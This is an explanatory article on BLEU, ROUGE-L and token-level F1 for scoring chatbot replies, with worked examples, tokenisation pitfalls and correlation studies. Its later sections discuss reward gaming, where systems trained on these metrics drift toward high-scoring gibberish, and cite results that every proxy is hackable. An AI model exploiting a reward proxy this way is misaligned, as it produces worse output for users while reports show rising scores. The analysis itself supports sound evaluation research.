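# BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 as measures of dialogue quality, and the risks of training on a combination of them

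## What BLEU, ROUGE-L and token-level F1 compute

BLEU, ROUGE-L and token-level F1 are automatic scores for machine-generated text. Each compares the text with a reference that a person (or, in some recent work, a strong language model) wrote for the same purpose, and gives a number between 0 and 1 based on the words and word sequences the two share. Researchers call such scores overlap metrics. In dialogue, the scored text is a system's reply, and the reference is usually what a person said at that point in a recorded conversation.

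Overlap metrics cost almost nothing to run and give the same reply the same score every time. Lin estimated in *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper that introduced the metric, that a simple manual evaluation for one American summarisation contest would take more than 3,000 hours of work. A program does the equivalent in minutes, but it only compares the words of a reply with those of a reference reply. It ignores the preceding conversation and gives a synonym, such as "movie" for "film", no more credit than an unrelated word.

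### How metrics for other tasks reached dialogue

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2002 because, according to *TensorBLEU* (2025), human evaluation of machine translation was slow and expensive. The method suits translation fairly well because the source sentence fixes most of what a good output must contain, so two competent translators will often choose the same words. ROUGE followed in 2004 as a set of measures for evaluating summaries. One of them, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest word sequence that two texts share.

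Token-level F1 originated in information retrieval, but its standard form comes from reading-comprehension tests. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a passage from the article. F1 gave partial credit to a system that chose a passage slightly too long or too short.

BLEU came into dialogue research in 2011, when Ritter, Cherry and Dolan treated replying on Twitter as a kind of translation, from a post into its response. They borrowed a translation system and its metric, BLEU. Other groups working on neural chatbots adopted BLEU in 2015 and 2016, according to *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016).

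F1 was one of three automatic scores used in ConvAI2, a 2018 competition for chatbots that had to make small talk while playing an assigned character. The organisers ranked 23 entrants on these scores and invited only the top seven to the round with human judges (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*). F1 is still used, for example in *BOS Summary* (2026), which reports it for QuAC, a test in which a system answers a series of questions about a text.

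Liu and colleagues point out that using these metrics for dialogue assumes a good reply must share many words with the reference. That was close to true for SQuAD, where Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against another's and got an F1 of 86.8 out of 100. The best F1 in ConvAI2 was 19.5. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the second is for a 2018 chatbot rather than a person, but part of the gap surely reflects how many different replies are reasonable in a chat.

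### An invitation to the cinema

An example from Liu and colleagues shows how the scores are calculated. Someone asks a friend what he would like to do tonight, and the friend suggests a film. In the recorded conversation, the first person declines, and that refusal is the reference. Reply A, also from Liu and colleagues, is a sensible acceptance. Replies B and C are invented. B is the refusal with one word replaced and another removed, and C is the refusal with its words in reverse order. All four texts are in lower case, with no punctuation except the apostrophe.

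| | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | nah i hate that stuff let's do something active | 9 |
| Reply A | oh sure heard the film about turing is out | 9 |
| Reply B | i love that stuff let's do something active | 8 |
| Reply C | active something do let's stuff that hate i nah | 9 |

### BLEU

BLEU works with n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four, it takes all the n-grams in the reply and computes the share that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as often as the reference contains it, a rule known as clipping. Without clipping, the reply "active active active active" would have perfect single-word precision. With it, one "active" counts and the precision is 1/4. In symbols, with *g* running over all n-grams of length *n*:

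$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\min\left(\text{count of } g \text{ in reply},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference}\right)}{\sum_{g}\text{count of } g \text{ in reply}}$$

The denominator belongs to the reply, which is what makes this a precision. (Liu and colleagues print the formula with the reference's n-grams underneath, which would turn it into a recall. The definition in Lin and Och, in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence*, has the candidate's n-grams there, as the word "precision" requires.)

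BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\right),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the length of the reply, *r* is the length of the reference, and *N* is almost always 4, hence the name BLEU-4. The penalty is needed because precision alone favours short replies. Every n-gram in the four-word reply "let's do something active" appears in the reference, so the reply would score 1 without the penalty. With the penalty, it scores e^(1−9/4), or 0.287.

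Reply B has one word, "love", that the reference lacks. That word spoils one of B's 8 single words, two of its 7 pairs, two of its 6 triples and two of its 5 four-word runs:

$$p_1=\tfrac{7}{8},\quad p_2=\tfrac{5}{7},\quad p_3=\tfrac{4}{6},\quad p_4=\tfrac{3}{5}$$

The product is 0.25 and its fourth root is 0.707. B is one word shorter than the reference, so BP is e^(1−9/8) = 0.882, and BLEU-4 comes to 0.707 × 0.882 = 0.624.

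Reply A shares no word with the reference and scores 0. Reply C also scores 0, even though all nine of its words match and p₁ is 9/9. Its reversed word order leaves no matching pairs of adjacent words, so p₂ is 0, which makes the geometric mean 0.

### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L drops the fixed n-gram lengths. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of reply and reference, which is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. A standard algorithm finds its length by filling in a table with a row for each word of one text and a column for each word of the other. Lin divides the length of the LCS by the length *m* of the reference for a recall, and by the length *n* of the reply for a precision:

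$$R=\frac{\text{LCS}}{m},\qquad P=\frac{\text{LCS}}{n},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

The parameter β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. At β = 1 the two count equally, and the formula simplifies to 2·LCS/(*m*+*n*).

For reply B, the longest common subsequence is "i that stuff let's do something active", which has seven words. Recall is 7/9, precision is 7/8, and ROUGE-L is 14/17 = 0.824. For reply C, the longest common subsequence is any single word, because every pair of words is in the wrong order, so ROUGE-L is 2/18 = 0.111.

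In the summarisation contest, Lin made β so large that only recall counted, which would lower B's score to 0.778. The contest's summaries had target lengths, which limited how many matches a system could collect by writing more. A chatbot's reply usually has no target length, so recall alone would let a rambling reply collect matching words without penalty. The balanced version, which Lin and Och tested on translations, therefore makes more sense for dialogue.

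Lin and Och designed ROUGE-L partly to fix a weakness of BLEU. They score two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", against the reference "police killed the gunman". Each candidate shares three words and one word pair with the reference, so BLEU over single words and pairs gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the candidate that keeps the meaning and 0.5 to the one that reverses it.

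Lin and Och also point out a weakness in ROUGE-L, which credits only one longest common subsequence. "The gunman police killed" contains both halves of the reference intact but gets credit for only one, so it also scores 0.5.

For replies of several sentences, Lin uses a further variant of ROUGE-L that matches each reference sentence against every candidate sentence and pools the matched words. If a reference sentence has five words, and one candidate sentence matches the first and second while another matches the first, third and fifth, the pooled match is four words out of five. A program that treats the whole reply as a single string can return a different score under the same name.

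### Token-level F1

A token is whatever unit the program splits the text into, for the moment a word. Rajpurkar and colleagues treat both texts as bags of tokens, which means that they keep track of how often each token occurs and throw away the order. With "shared" for the number of tokens in common:

$$P=\frac{\text{shared}}{\text{tokens in reply}},\qquad R=\frac{\text{shared}}{\text{tokens in reference}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

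F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to twice the number of shared tokens divided by the combined length of the reply and the reference. Reply B shares seven tokens with the reference and scores 14/17 = 0.824, the same as its ROUGE-L. Reply C shares all nine and scores 18/18 = 1.0.

Every word in a common subsequence is also a shared word, so ROUGE-L with β = 1 can never exceed F1, as Lin notes. The two scores are equal when the shared words appear in the same order in both texts, which is why B's scores match.

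Dinan and colleagues word the definition of precision for dialogue slightly differently, as the fraction of words in the system's reply that occur in the human one. Taken literally, this definition gives "active active active active" a precision of 1, whereas counting with bags gives 1/4. The difference hardly matters for ordinary sentences but could matter a good deal for a system that repeats itself.

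| | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A (sensible, accepts) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply B (reverses the meaning) | 0.624 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Reply C (gibberish) | 0 | 0.111 | 1.0 |

All three metrics score B higher than A because B has most of the reference's words in the same order. But B is a poor reply to the invitation, since it professes love for films and then proposes doing something else. C gets a perfect F1 score because F1 ignores word order. BLEU and ROUGE-L depend on order in different ways, and both rank C at or near the bottom.

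### Whole test sets, single replies and smoothing

Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for a whole test set, or corpus. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the matches and the n-gram totals over all the replies and divides only at the end, instead of averaging the scores of single replies. Suppose the three replies made up a test set, each scored against the same reference. Together they have 16 matching words out of 26, 5 pairs out of 23, 4 triples out of 20 and 3 four-word runs out of 17. The replies total 26 words and the references 27, so corpus-level BLEU is 0.252, while the average of the three separate scores is 0.208. C's nine matching words raise the corpus-level score, but its sentence-level score is zero because it has no matching pairs. This difference does not arise with ROUGE-L and F1, which are usually computed for each text and then averaged.

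Zero counts are normal in a single reply, though they hardly ever arise in a test set of thousands of sentences. Lin and Och (2004) therefore smoothed the counts in *ORANGE*, a separate paper on how to test metrics, by adding one to both the matches and the total for every n-gram length above one. Reply C's precisions then become 9/9, 1/9, 1/8 and 1/7, and its score rises from 0 to 0.211. B's score rises from 0.624 to 0.660. A's stays at 0 because it has no matching words and smoothing doesn't change the single-word counts.

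The score also depends on the smoothing method. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) introduced sacreBLEU, a scoring program intended to standardise the metric. One of its options is exponential smoothing, which counts half a match at the first n-gram length that has none, a quarter at the next, and so on. With this method C scores 0.083, well under half its score with add-one smoothing.

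When a reply has few long matches, most of its score can come from the smoothing rule. Liu and colleagues found this in real chatbot output. Only four replies in their sample had a BLEU-4 above one in a billion, and the others scored above zero only because of a tiny smoothing constant. They described BLEU-4 as behaving like a scaled, noisy version of BLEU-2, which counts matches no longer than word pairs. They recommended BLEU-2 for anyone who still chooses to use BLEU for dialogue.

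### Several references

One natural response to reply A's score of zero is to collect more references, which all three metrics can use. BLEU can match an n-gram in any of the references. F1 and ROUGE-L score the reply against each reference and keep the best result, although the details vary. For ROUGE-L, Lin and Och take the highest precision and the highest recall separately before combining them, so the two can come from different references.

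Suppose a second person had answered the same invitation with "sure i heard the turing film is out". Reply A shares seven words with that answer, so its F1 rises from 0 to 0.824, the same as B's, and its ROUGE-L rises to 0.706. Its unsmoothed BLEU-4 stays at 0 because A and the new reference share no three-word sequence.

The size of the effect on a full test set depends on the task. Post scored the output of one English–Finnish translation system and got a BLEU of 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two, on the 0 to 100 scale that translation researchers prefer. Older Arabic and Chinese test sets came with four references, and Post remarks that scores in the high 40s on those sets gave people an inflated idea of how good the systems were.

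Dialogue researchers rarely have four references, because a recorded conversation supplies only one for each message. In 2015, Sordoni and colleagues took 15 further references for each message from replies elsewhere in their Twitter data. This takes little effort, but it lets in replies that nobody gave to that message. In the same year, Galley and colleagues proposed deltaBLEU, a version of BLEU that uses several references, each rated for quality by people. Liu and colleagues considered such ratings impractical to obtain in most cases.

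### Tokenisation and normalisation

Before counting, a program has to split the text into tokens, and most programs also convert it to lowercase or remove punctuation. These steps can change a score by more than the improvement a paper reports.

The same reply can get different BLEU scores depending on how it is tokenised. When "let's" is one token, reply B has a BLEU-4 of 0.624. Many tokenisers split it into "let" and "'s", which gives B an extra matching token and longer matching runs, and raises the score to 0.672.

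Post measured the effect by processing one real system's translations and the references in several common ways. BLEU for the same German-to-English translations ranged from 31.2 to 33.0, the widest gap among twelve language directions. The average gap was around 1.0. Ignoring capitalization raised the 33.0 to 34.2. Replacing rare words in both texts with a single "unknown" marker, so that any two rare words match, raised the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post calls this last scenario hypothetical but easy to fall into.

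Tokenisation distorts BLEU more when the text is unusual. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, the written labels that linguists use for signs, some of which end in an asterisk. BLEU's default tokeniser splits off the asterisks as separate words, and matches between them raise one sentence's score from 10.18 to 25.61. A tokeniser could have a similar effect on chat, which is full of emoji, links and usernames.

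The conventions for F1 come from SQuAD, which lower-cases all text, strips punctuation, and deletes "a", "an" and "the". Deleting articles can lower a score as well as raise it. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) compares the answer "a dog in the garden" with the correct "a cat in the garden". Without articles, two of three tokens match, so F1 is 0.667. With articles, four of five would match, and F1 would be 0.8.

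Stripping punctuation also keeps replies from gaining credit for matching punctuation marks. If full stops counted as tokens, adding one to the end of reply A would give it a token in common with the reference, where it now has none.

Words are a poor unit for comparing answers in languages that express grammar through word endings, so *KorQuAD1.0* (2019), a Korean counterpart of SQuAD, counts characters instead. In its example, the correct answer is a single written word of three characters meaning "for 5 days", and the system's answer is the first two characters, meaning "5 days". Word-level F1 is 0, but character-level F1 is 0.8, the same as word-level F1 for the English phrases.

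A score therefore means little without its settings. To address this, Post wrote a program that does its own tokenising, manages the references itself, and prints a line recording every setting. But *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that authors still copied BLEU scores from earlier work and compared them with their own without knowing exactly how the earlier text had been tokenised.

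When a system outputs more than the bare answer, the evaluator must also decide which part to score. For models that write out their reasoning, *BOS Summary* scores only the text after the word "Answer" and cuts off anything the model writes for the next turn of the conversation.

### Correlation with human ratings

Researchers test whether a metric tracks quality by collecting human ratings of the same texts and computing the correlation between the ratings and the metric's scores, a number from −1 to +1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlation first converts both sets to ranks, so it measures only how closely their orderings agree. If three replies have metric scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and human ratings of 1, 2 and 3, Spearman is 1 because the order is the same, but Pearson is 0.92 because the ratings rise in equal steps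 and the scores don't.

What counts as one data point matters just as much. A response-level correlation pairs each reply's score with its rating, while a system-level correlation pairs each system's average score with its average rating. The system-level correlation is often much higher because averaging over thousands of replies tends to cancel a metric's random errors, though not errors that all go in the same direction.

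System-level correlations also rest on few data points. The Chinese–English translation data that Lin and Och used had 919 sentences but only eight systems, too few to separate many quite different metrics statistically. In *ORANGE*, Lin and Och warned that a metric with a high correlation over a corpus might not have one on individual sentences. Liu and colleagues measured correlation on individual replies.

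### Comparing systems and training them

Researchers use the three metrics in two ways. The first is to compare systems, by running two chatbots on the same test set and seeing which has the higher average score. For this use, only the order of the averages has to be right. A metric can score many individual replies wrongly and still be useful, provided that its errors affect both systems similarly.

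The other use is as a reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The system writes a reply, the metric scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This requires scoring millions of individual replies. *TensorBLEU* describes a tool built for this purpose, which computes sentence-level BLEU for a batch of texts on the graphics processor used for training.

A metric used as a reward has to score single replies accurately, and the details of smoothing and normalisation matter in ways they don't when the metric is only used to report results. If every reply the system tries scores zero, the scores can't steer training towards any of them, and if the scores differ only because of a smoothing constant, training will favour some replies because of that constant.

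In both uses, the score is a proxy for the quality people care about. Researchers can compare finished systems without anyone having tried to exploit the difference between score and quality, but training favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the reply. Lin and Och warned of a form of this problem in 2004, when they wrote that translation systems optimised for single-word measures might produce text that has the right content but does not read fluently. Reply C, with its F1 of 1.0, is an extreme example of such text.

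## Four views on using these metrics

Researchers who know the weaknesses of overlap metrics still disagree about how to use them. Some think overlap with a good reference is adequate both for comparing systems and for training them. Others want dialogue research to stop using the metrics. A third group would combine several metrics so that each makes up for what the others miss. A fourth worries mainly about training, because it expects a system trained on any proxy, combined or not, to exploit that proxy's faults. Many people hold more than one of these views.

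### Cheap and good enough

BLEU was based on the idea that matching single words show a translation has the right content, and matching longer sequences show it reads fluently. The score only has to track quality closely enough for developers to test an idea without paying human judges each time.

Dinan and colleagues, the ConvAI2 organisers, point out that training a chatbot offline, on stored conversations instead of live users, requires an objective that a computer can calculate, and that such objectives usually relate to automatic metrics. They doubt that the metrics can separate two chatbots of similar quality. But an untrained model does badly on all of them, and the organisers expect that training it on any one will make people rate it higher. A metric could therefore be useful for training a chatbot even if it is too imprecise to pick the winner of a competition.

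Offline training usually teaches a model to predict each next word of a human reply from the human's own words up to that point. In use, the model has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. This mismatch, called exposure bias, was one reason researchers turned to rewards, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025). Training with a reward trains the model on text it generates, and metrics were obvious candidates for the reward because people had designed them to approximate human judgement.

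Today the main alternative to an overlap metric is a reward model, which learns to score replies from people's choices between them. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue for BLEU instead. Reward models need large collections of human preferences and must be built on a powerful language model, whereas references already exist in public datasets or can come from a strong model. Chang and colleagues concede that many requests have no single right answer, that one reference may not capture everything people want from a reply, and that systems can game word matching. They respond that earlier attempts to train on BLEU suffered from weaker starting models, poorer references and less stable algorithms.

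Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores several replies to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) uses it with BLEU as the reward to train models to answer spoken questions and translate speech.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, defend the use of references but consider BLEU a noisy reward because it misses the content people care about most. They have a language model pick out the main points of the reference and a few keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. For each point, they find the longest common subsequence of the keywords in the reply and the reference, and divide its length by that of the longer keyword list. The content reward is the average of these scores.

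Suppose the refusal to see a film has two main points, with the keywords "hate" and "something active". Reply B, which replaces "hate" with "love", scores 0 on the first point and 1 on the second, so its content reward is 0.5, compared with an F1 of 0.824. Reply A, the sensible acceptance, still gets 0.

### Too many good replies

That zero illustrates the main objection to overlap metrics. Liu and colleagues argue that a conversation allows many good replies. Accepting the film, declining it, asking what is on and suggesting dinner are all fine replies to the invitation. The reference records only the one a particular person chose, so a low score may reflect only a different choice.

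More references would help in principle, but Liu and colleagues think overlap metrics would need too many for a reasonable reply to match one. They also object to how dialogue researchers adopted the metrics, because evidence that BLEU tracks quality in translation does not show that it does so in dialogue. They argue that a metric should be checked against human judgement on each new task before anyone uses it to evaluate that task. Without that check, a statistically significant difference between two chatbots' scores may have nothing to do with which one people would prefer.

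Liu and colleagues allow one likely exception, for systems that first decide what to communicate (for instance, that a restaurant is cheap and central) and then use a separate component to put it into words. BLEU may work better for this second step because it resembles translation. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) criticises BLEU even for this kind of task. In one example, the system had to ask an open question about cooking fish. It wrote "Do you like to cook fish?", which got a very low BLEU score. The only word pair this shares with the reference, "What's your favourite fish to cook?", is "to cook". The example isn't perfect, because the system asked a yes/no question. Another of the paper's examples, the greeting "Hello!", also scored badly and is harder to fault.

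*MPCEval* (2026) extends the objection to conversations among several people and proposes reference-free scores for separate qualities such as novelty and relevance. Liu and colleagues hoped for a metric that would take the conversation into account, perhaps one learned from human ratings. They admitted that building it might be as hard as building a good chatbot, in which case researchers would always need human judges as well.

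### Several metrics instead of one

The same failures can also support using more metrics. Dinan and colleagues believe that each ConvAI2 metric captured part of what people want, so a system trained on only one may neglect something important. One was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the words of human replies. It doesn't evaluate the search procedure that turns those predictions into a whole reply. Another, hits@1, tests whether a model can pick the real reply out of twenty candidates. The conversation so far always comes from a human transcript, so the test doesn't measure how the model handles a conversation it has helped to steer.

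Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, reason similarly about summaries. A good summary contains the most important information and doesn't contradict its source, but ROUGE gives every word equal weight and can't detect a contradiction. They therefore add a version of ROUGE that gives important words more weight, and a classifier that estimates whether each sentence follows from the reference summary. The classifier also has a loophole, because it gives very short sentences misleadingly high scores, so they correct for length.

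A combination of metrics is attractive for training because a trick has to work on several scores at once. Reply C, the reversed sentence, has a perfect F1, but its average over F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 is only 0.37.

A composite reward combines several scores, usually as a weighted sum. The weights are hard to choose because some scores vary more than others. If F1 varies by 0.5 among the replies to a prompt and BLEU varies by only 0.02, equal weights leave BLEU with almost no influence. Instead of choosing weights, Pasunuru and Bansal alternate between rewards, using one for a small batch of training examples and the other for the next batch. This probably doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a score that varies more still produces larger updates, and over many batches the effect should be close to that of an equally weighted sum.

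More recent researchers also favour varied rewards. Gehrmann argues that a diverse set of rewards can reduce the problems of a single objective, and points to the growing use of rubrics, lists of specific criteria for a good answer. Jiang and colleagues average their content reward with a style reward, which uses small programs written by a language model to check properties such as length and formatting.

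### A sum of proxies is still a proxy

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe how a system can earn increasing rewards with poor text. Researchers validate a metric on text from existing systems, but training then changes the system, which begins to write kinds of text that the validation didn't cover. Pang and colleagues discuss rewards learned from human ratings, but overlap metrics have the same problem, since their formulas score any string of words.

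Even a very rare error can be enough. Suppose a metric gives decent replies 0.5, and gives 0.9 to a kind of gibberish that the system writes once in 10,000 replies. A validation study of a few hundred replies would probably never come across the gibberish. Now someone trains the system with a KL penalty, a cost for moving its word probabilities away from those of the starting model. The ideal result of such training is known exactly. If *p*₀(*y*) is the starting probability of reply *y* and *r*(*y*) is its reward, the final probability is

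$$p_k(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{\,k\,r(y)}$$

where *k* is larger when the penalty is weaker. At *k* = 10, gibberish makes up 0.5% of replies. At *k* = 20 it makes up 23%, and at *k* = 30 it makes up 94%. The average reward rises all the way, from 0.50 to 0.88. Researchers call training past the point where a higher proxy score goes with lower real quality over-optimisation.

This calculation applies whether *r* is one metric or a sum of ten. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value. Each attribute has a minimum level, and the attributes compete for limited resources. The proxy counts only some of the attributes and rises whenever one of those rises. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser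 could get a higher score by taking resources from an omitted attribute and using them for a counted one. The argument applies less clearly to text, because the same word can both match the reference and answer the question.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and finds conditions under which a proxy can lead to catastrophe even if it includes every attribute people value. In its example, the state people like least scores highest on the proxy. As optimisation gets stronger, the probability of ending up in or near that state approaches one.

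Pang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Skalse and colleagues (2022), who call a proxy hackable if some change to the system would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues find that, trivial cases aside, every proxy is hackable. For Pang and colleagues, the practical question is then whether a given proxy is safe enough to use. As remedies, they discuss keeping the system close to its starting point and collecting new human ratings as its text changes. A finer-grained version of BLEU is unlikely to solve the problem. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on machine translation, argues that BLEU scores for partial sentences or single words still miss subtle differences in meaning.

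### Valid for comparison, unsafe to optimise

Some of these views conflict less than they seem to, because comparing systems and training them apply a metric to different text. A metric used for comparison has to be accurate on the text the systems already write, while a metric used as a reward has to be accurate on whatever text scores highest. The metric in the gibberish example works well enough for comparison but fails badly as a reward.

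So a researcher can, without contradiction, use F1 to narrow a field of chatbots but refuse to train on it. Chang and colleagues do the reverse, training on BLEU but using language models and human raters to judge the results. Gehrmann thinks researchers should build metrics and reward models by the same methods, but that "one cannot be used to replace the other".

Using one metric for both purposes causes a further problem, which Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call metric interference. Normally a metric *M* compares a system's output *h*(*x*) with a reference *r*. Once developers have used *M* to shape the system, the output depends on *M* as well:

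$$M\big(x,\,h(x),\,r\big)\quad\longrightarrow\quad M\big(x,\,h(x;M),\,r\big)$$

A higher score can then mean better text, or merely text that suits the metric.

Pombal and colleagues tested this on English–Chinese translation by generating 20 candidates for each sentence and using a metric to choose one. When they used COMET, a neural metric, COMET scores rose by almost two points on average even for translations whose character overlap with the reference did not improve. Normally, when two systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Choosing with BLEURT, a related neural metric, also inflated the COMET scores, but by less.

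Training on BLEU and then checking the result with ROUGE-L is risky, since the two reward many of the same matches. But the evidence that this distorts scores comes from neural metrics. When Pombal and colleagues chose translations with BLEU, every score, including BLEU, stayed within half a point of the baseline. Choosing among 20 candidates also optimizes a metric much less strongly than training on it does.

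### What the disagreement turns on

The remaining disagreement is mostly about facts, and the most basic question is whether the scores correlate with human judgements of replies at all. If they don't, the critics are right about using them for comparison, and there is little reason to expect them to work as rewards. The answer may well differ between casual chat and more constrained tasks.

Another question is whether the scores still measure quality once a model is trained on them. The gibberish calculation shows how a metric can fail, but not how often real metrics do. That depends on whether bad replies with high scores exist and whether training is strong enough to make the model produce them.

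Combining metrics helps less when they make the same mistakes. BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 all score reply A at zero, so any weighted combination of them does too. A classifier that detects contradictions makes different mistakes, so adding it would help more.

It is less clear whether strong models and good references change the answer, as Chang and colleagues believe. Pang and colleagues argue that a better training algorithm makes high rewards easier to reach without making them a better sign of good text. They also cite experiments with games and simulators in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more fully and did worse at the intended task. But a strong starting model writes less gibberish for training to amplify, and a good reference answer to a factual question contains facts that any good answer would share. Good replies to a cinema invitation need not share any facts, so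 a better reference may help much less there.

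## Do the scores follow human judgements of replies?

Overlap metrics follow human judgements of single chat replies only weakly. Most published correlations with human ratings lie between 0 and 0.35, and they depend heavily on the kind of conversation and the quality of the systems. Correlations for whole systems are sometimes much higher, but most studies compared too few systems for those figures to be reliable.

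### Replies from Twitter and an Ubuntu help forum

Liu and colleagues tested the metrics on a collection of casual Twitter exchanges and on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, which contains technical chats about solving problems with the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversations from each collection and gathered five possible next replies to each conversation.

One of the five replies was a random line from elsewhere in the data. Two came from retrieval models, which choose an existing human message instead of writing a new one. The simpler model looked for shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, and the other used a pair of neural networks to estimate how well a message fits a conversation. The fourth reply came from HRED, a neural network that writes its own text, and a person wrote the fifth. This gave 100 replies per collection, ranging from irrelevant to very good.

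Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 to 5 for how reasonable it was in context. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers whose ratings barely agreed with the others', then computed the Spearman correlations.

| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

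On Twitter, BLEU-2 and BLEU-4 had a statistically significant correlation with the human ratings, but BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L did not. No metric did on Ubuntu. Liu and colleagues suspect that good Ubuntu replies depend on specific technical words that the models rarely produced, and that Ubuntu may also allow a wider range of replies. They did not test F1.

The figures in the bottom row are a demanding standard, because each half averages the ratings of about a dozen people, which removes most individual quirks. Individual raters agree less, and in a later study the average correlation between pairs of them was about 0.7. BLEU-2's correlation of 0.36 is far below that too, and means that its ranking of the replies accounts for about 13% of the variation in the human ranking. Liu and colleagues noticed that much of this correlation seemed to come from a cluster of replies with a BLEU of zero and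 low ratings. BLEU-2 identified some of the bad replies, but its scores for the rest had little relation to the human ratings.

A hundred replies is a small sample. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for BLEU-2's correlation is 0.17 to 0.52 on Twitter and −0.16 to 0.23 on Ubuntu. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, since five replies to the same conversation aren't independent. The survey therefore rules out a strong correlation on Ubuntu, but not a weak one.

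Two further tests on the Twitter replies looked at what BLEU was responding to. In one, Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "i". If BLEU-2 mainly measured shared content, its correlation should have survived this. It fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Much of the agreement apparently came from word pairs that included a common word or a punctuation mark. (Removing words also makes short replies shorter, which leaves fewer pairs to match, so this isn't quite a clean test.)

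The other test compared replies close to the reference in length with the rest. The 47 replies within about six words of the reference's length had an average BLEU-2 of 0.074, while the remaining 53 averaged 0.042. Human ratings hardly differed, at 2.66 and 2.57. The gap in BLEU-2 is unsurprising, because short replies incur BLEU's brevity penalty and long ones tend to have low precision.

One of the Twitter conversations shows both problems. Someone learns a stadium's capacity, and the reference reply thanks the other person at some length. People rated the proposed reply, "makes sense. thanks!", highly, but its BLEU-2 was close to zero because it shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference.

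### Relevance and fluency

Liu and colleagues asked raters only how well each reply fit the conversation, not how well it was written. People had written four of the five replies to each conversation (retrieval models select messages that people wrote), so there was little point in rating fluency.

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, collected separate ratings for the two qualities. They took 60 conversations each from PersonaChat, in which speakers play assigned characters, and Topical-Chat, in which each reply should draw on a given fact. For each conversation, they collected replies from several systems and had a person write a new one. Three of six dialogue researchers rated each reply. Among other things, they judged whether a person would naturally say the reply and whether it was a valid continuation of the conversation. The correlations below are Spearman's, calculated on single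 replies.

| | Topical-Chat: natural | Topical-Chat: fits context | Topical-Chat: overall | PersonaChat: natural | PersonaChat: fits context | PersonaChat: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

These correlations are based on 300 replies for Topical-Chat and 240 for PersonaChat, so anything below about 0.11 on Topical-Chat or 0.13 on PersonaChat could be chance. By that standard, F1 had no detectable relationship with naturalness on either dataset. On PersonaChat, the only correlation in the table distinguishable from zero is 0.15, between BLEU-4 and how well a reply fits the context.

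The metrics tend to track relevance a little better than fluency. Some of the difference may come from the ratings, because pairs of raters agreed less about naturalness (0.49 and 0.48) than about context (0.56 and 0.61). ROUGE-L's correlation with how interesting raters found a reply was 0.30 on Topical-Chat but −0.14 on PersonaChat, where replies with more overlap were, if anything, rated slightly less interesting.

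Another score followed human judgements of the same replies more closely. Mehri and Eskenazi trained a language model to tell the real next message in a conversation from a random one, and used its estimate as a score, without a reference reply. On PersonaChat, this score correlated at 0.56 with the context ratings.

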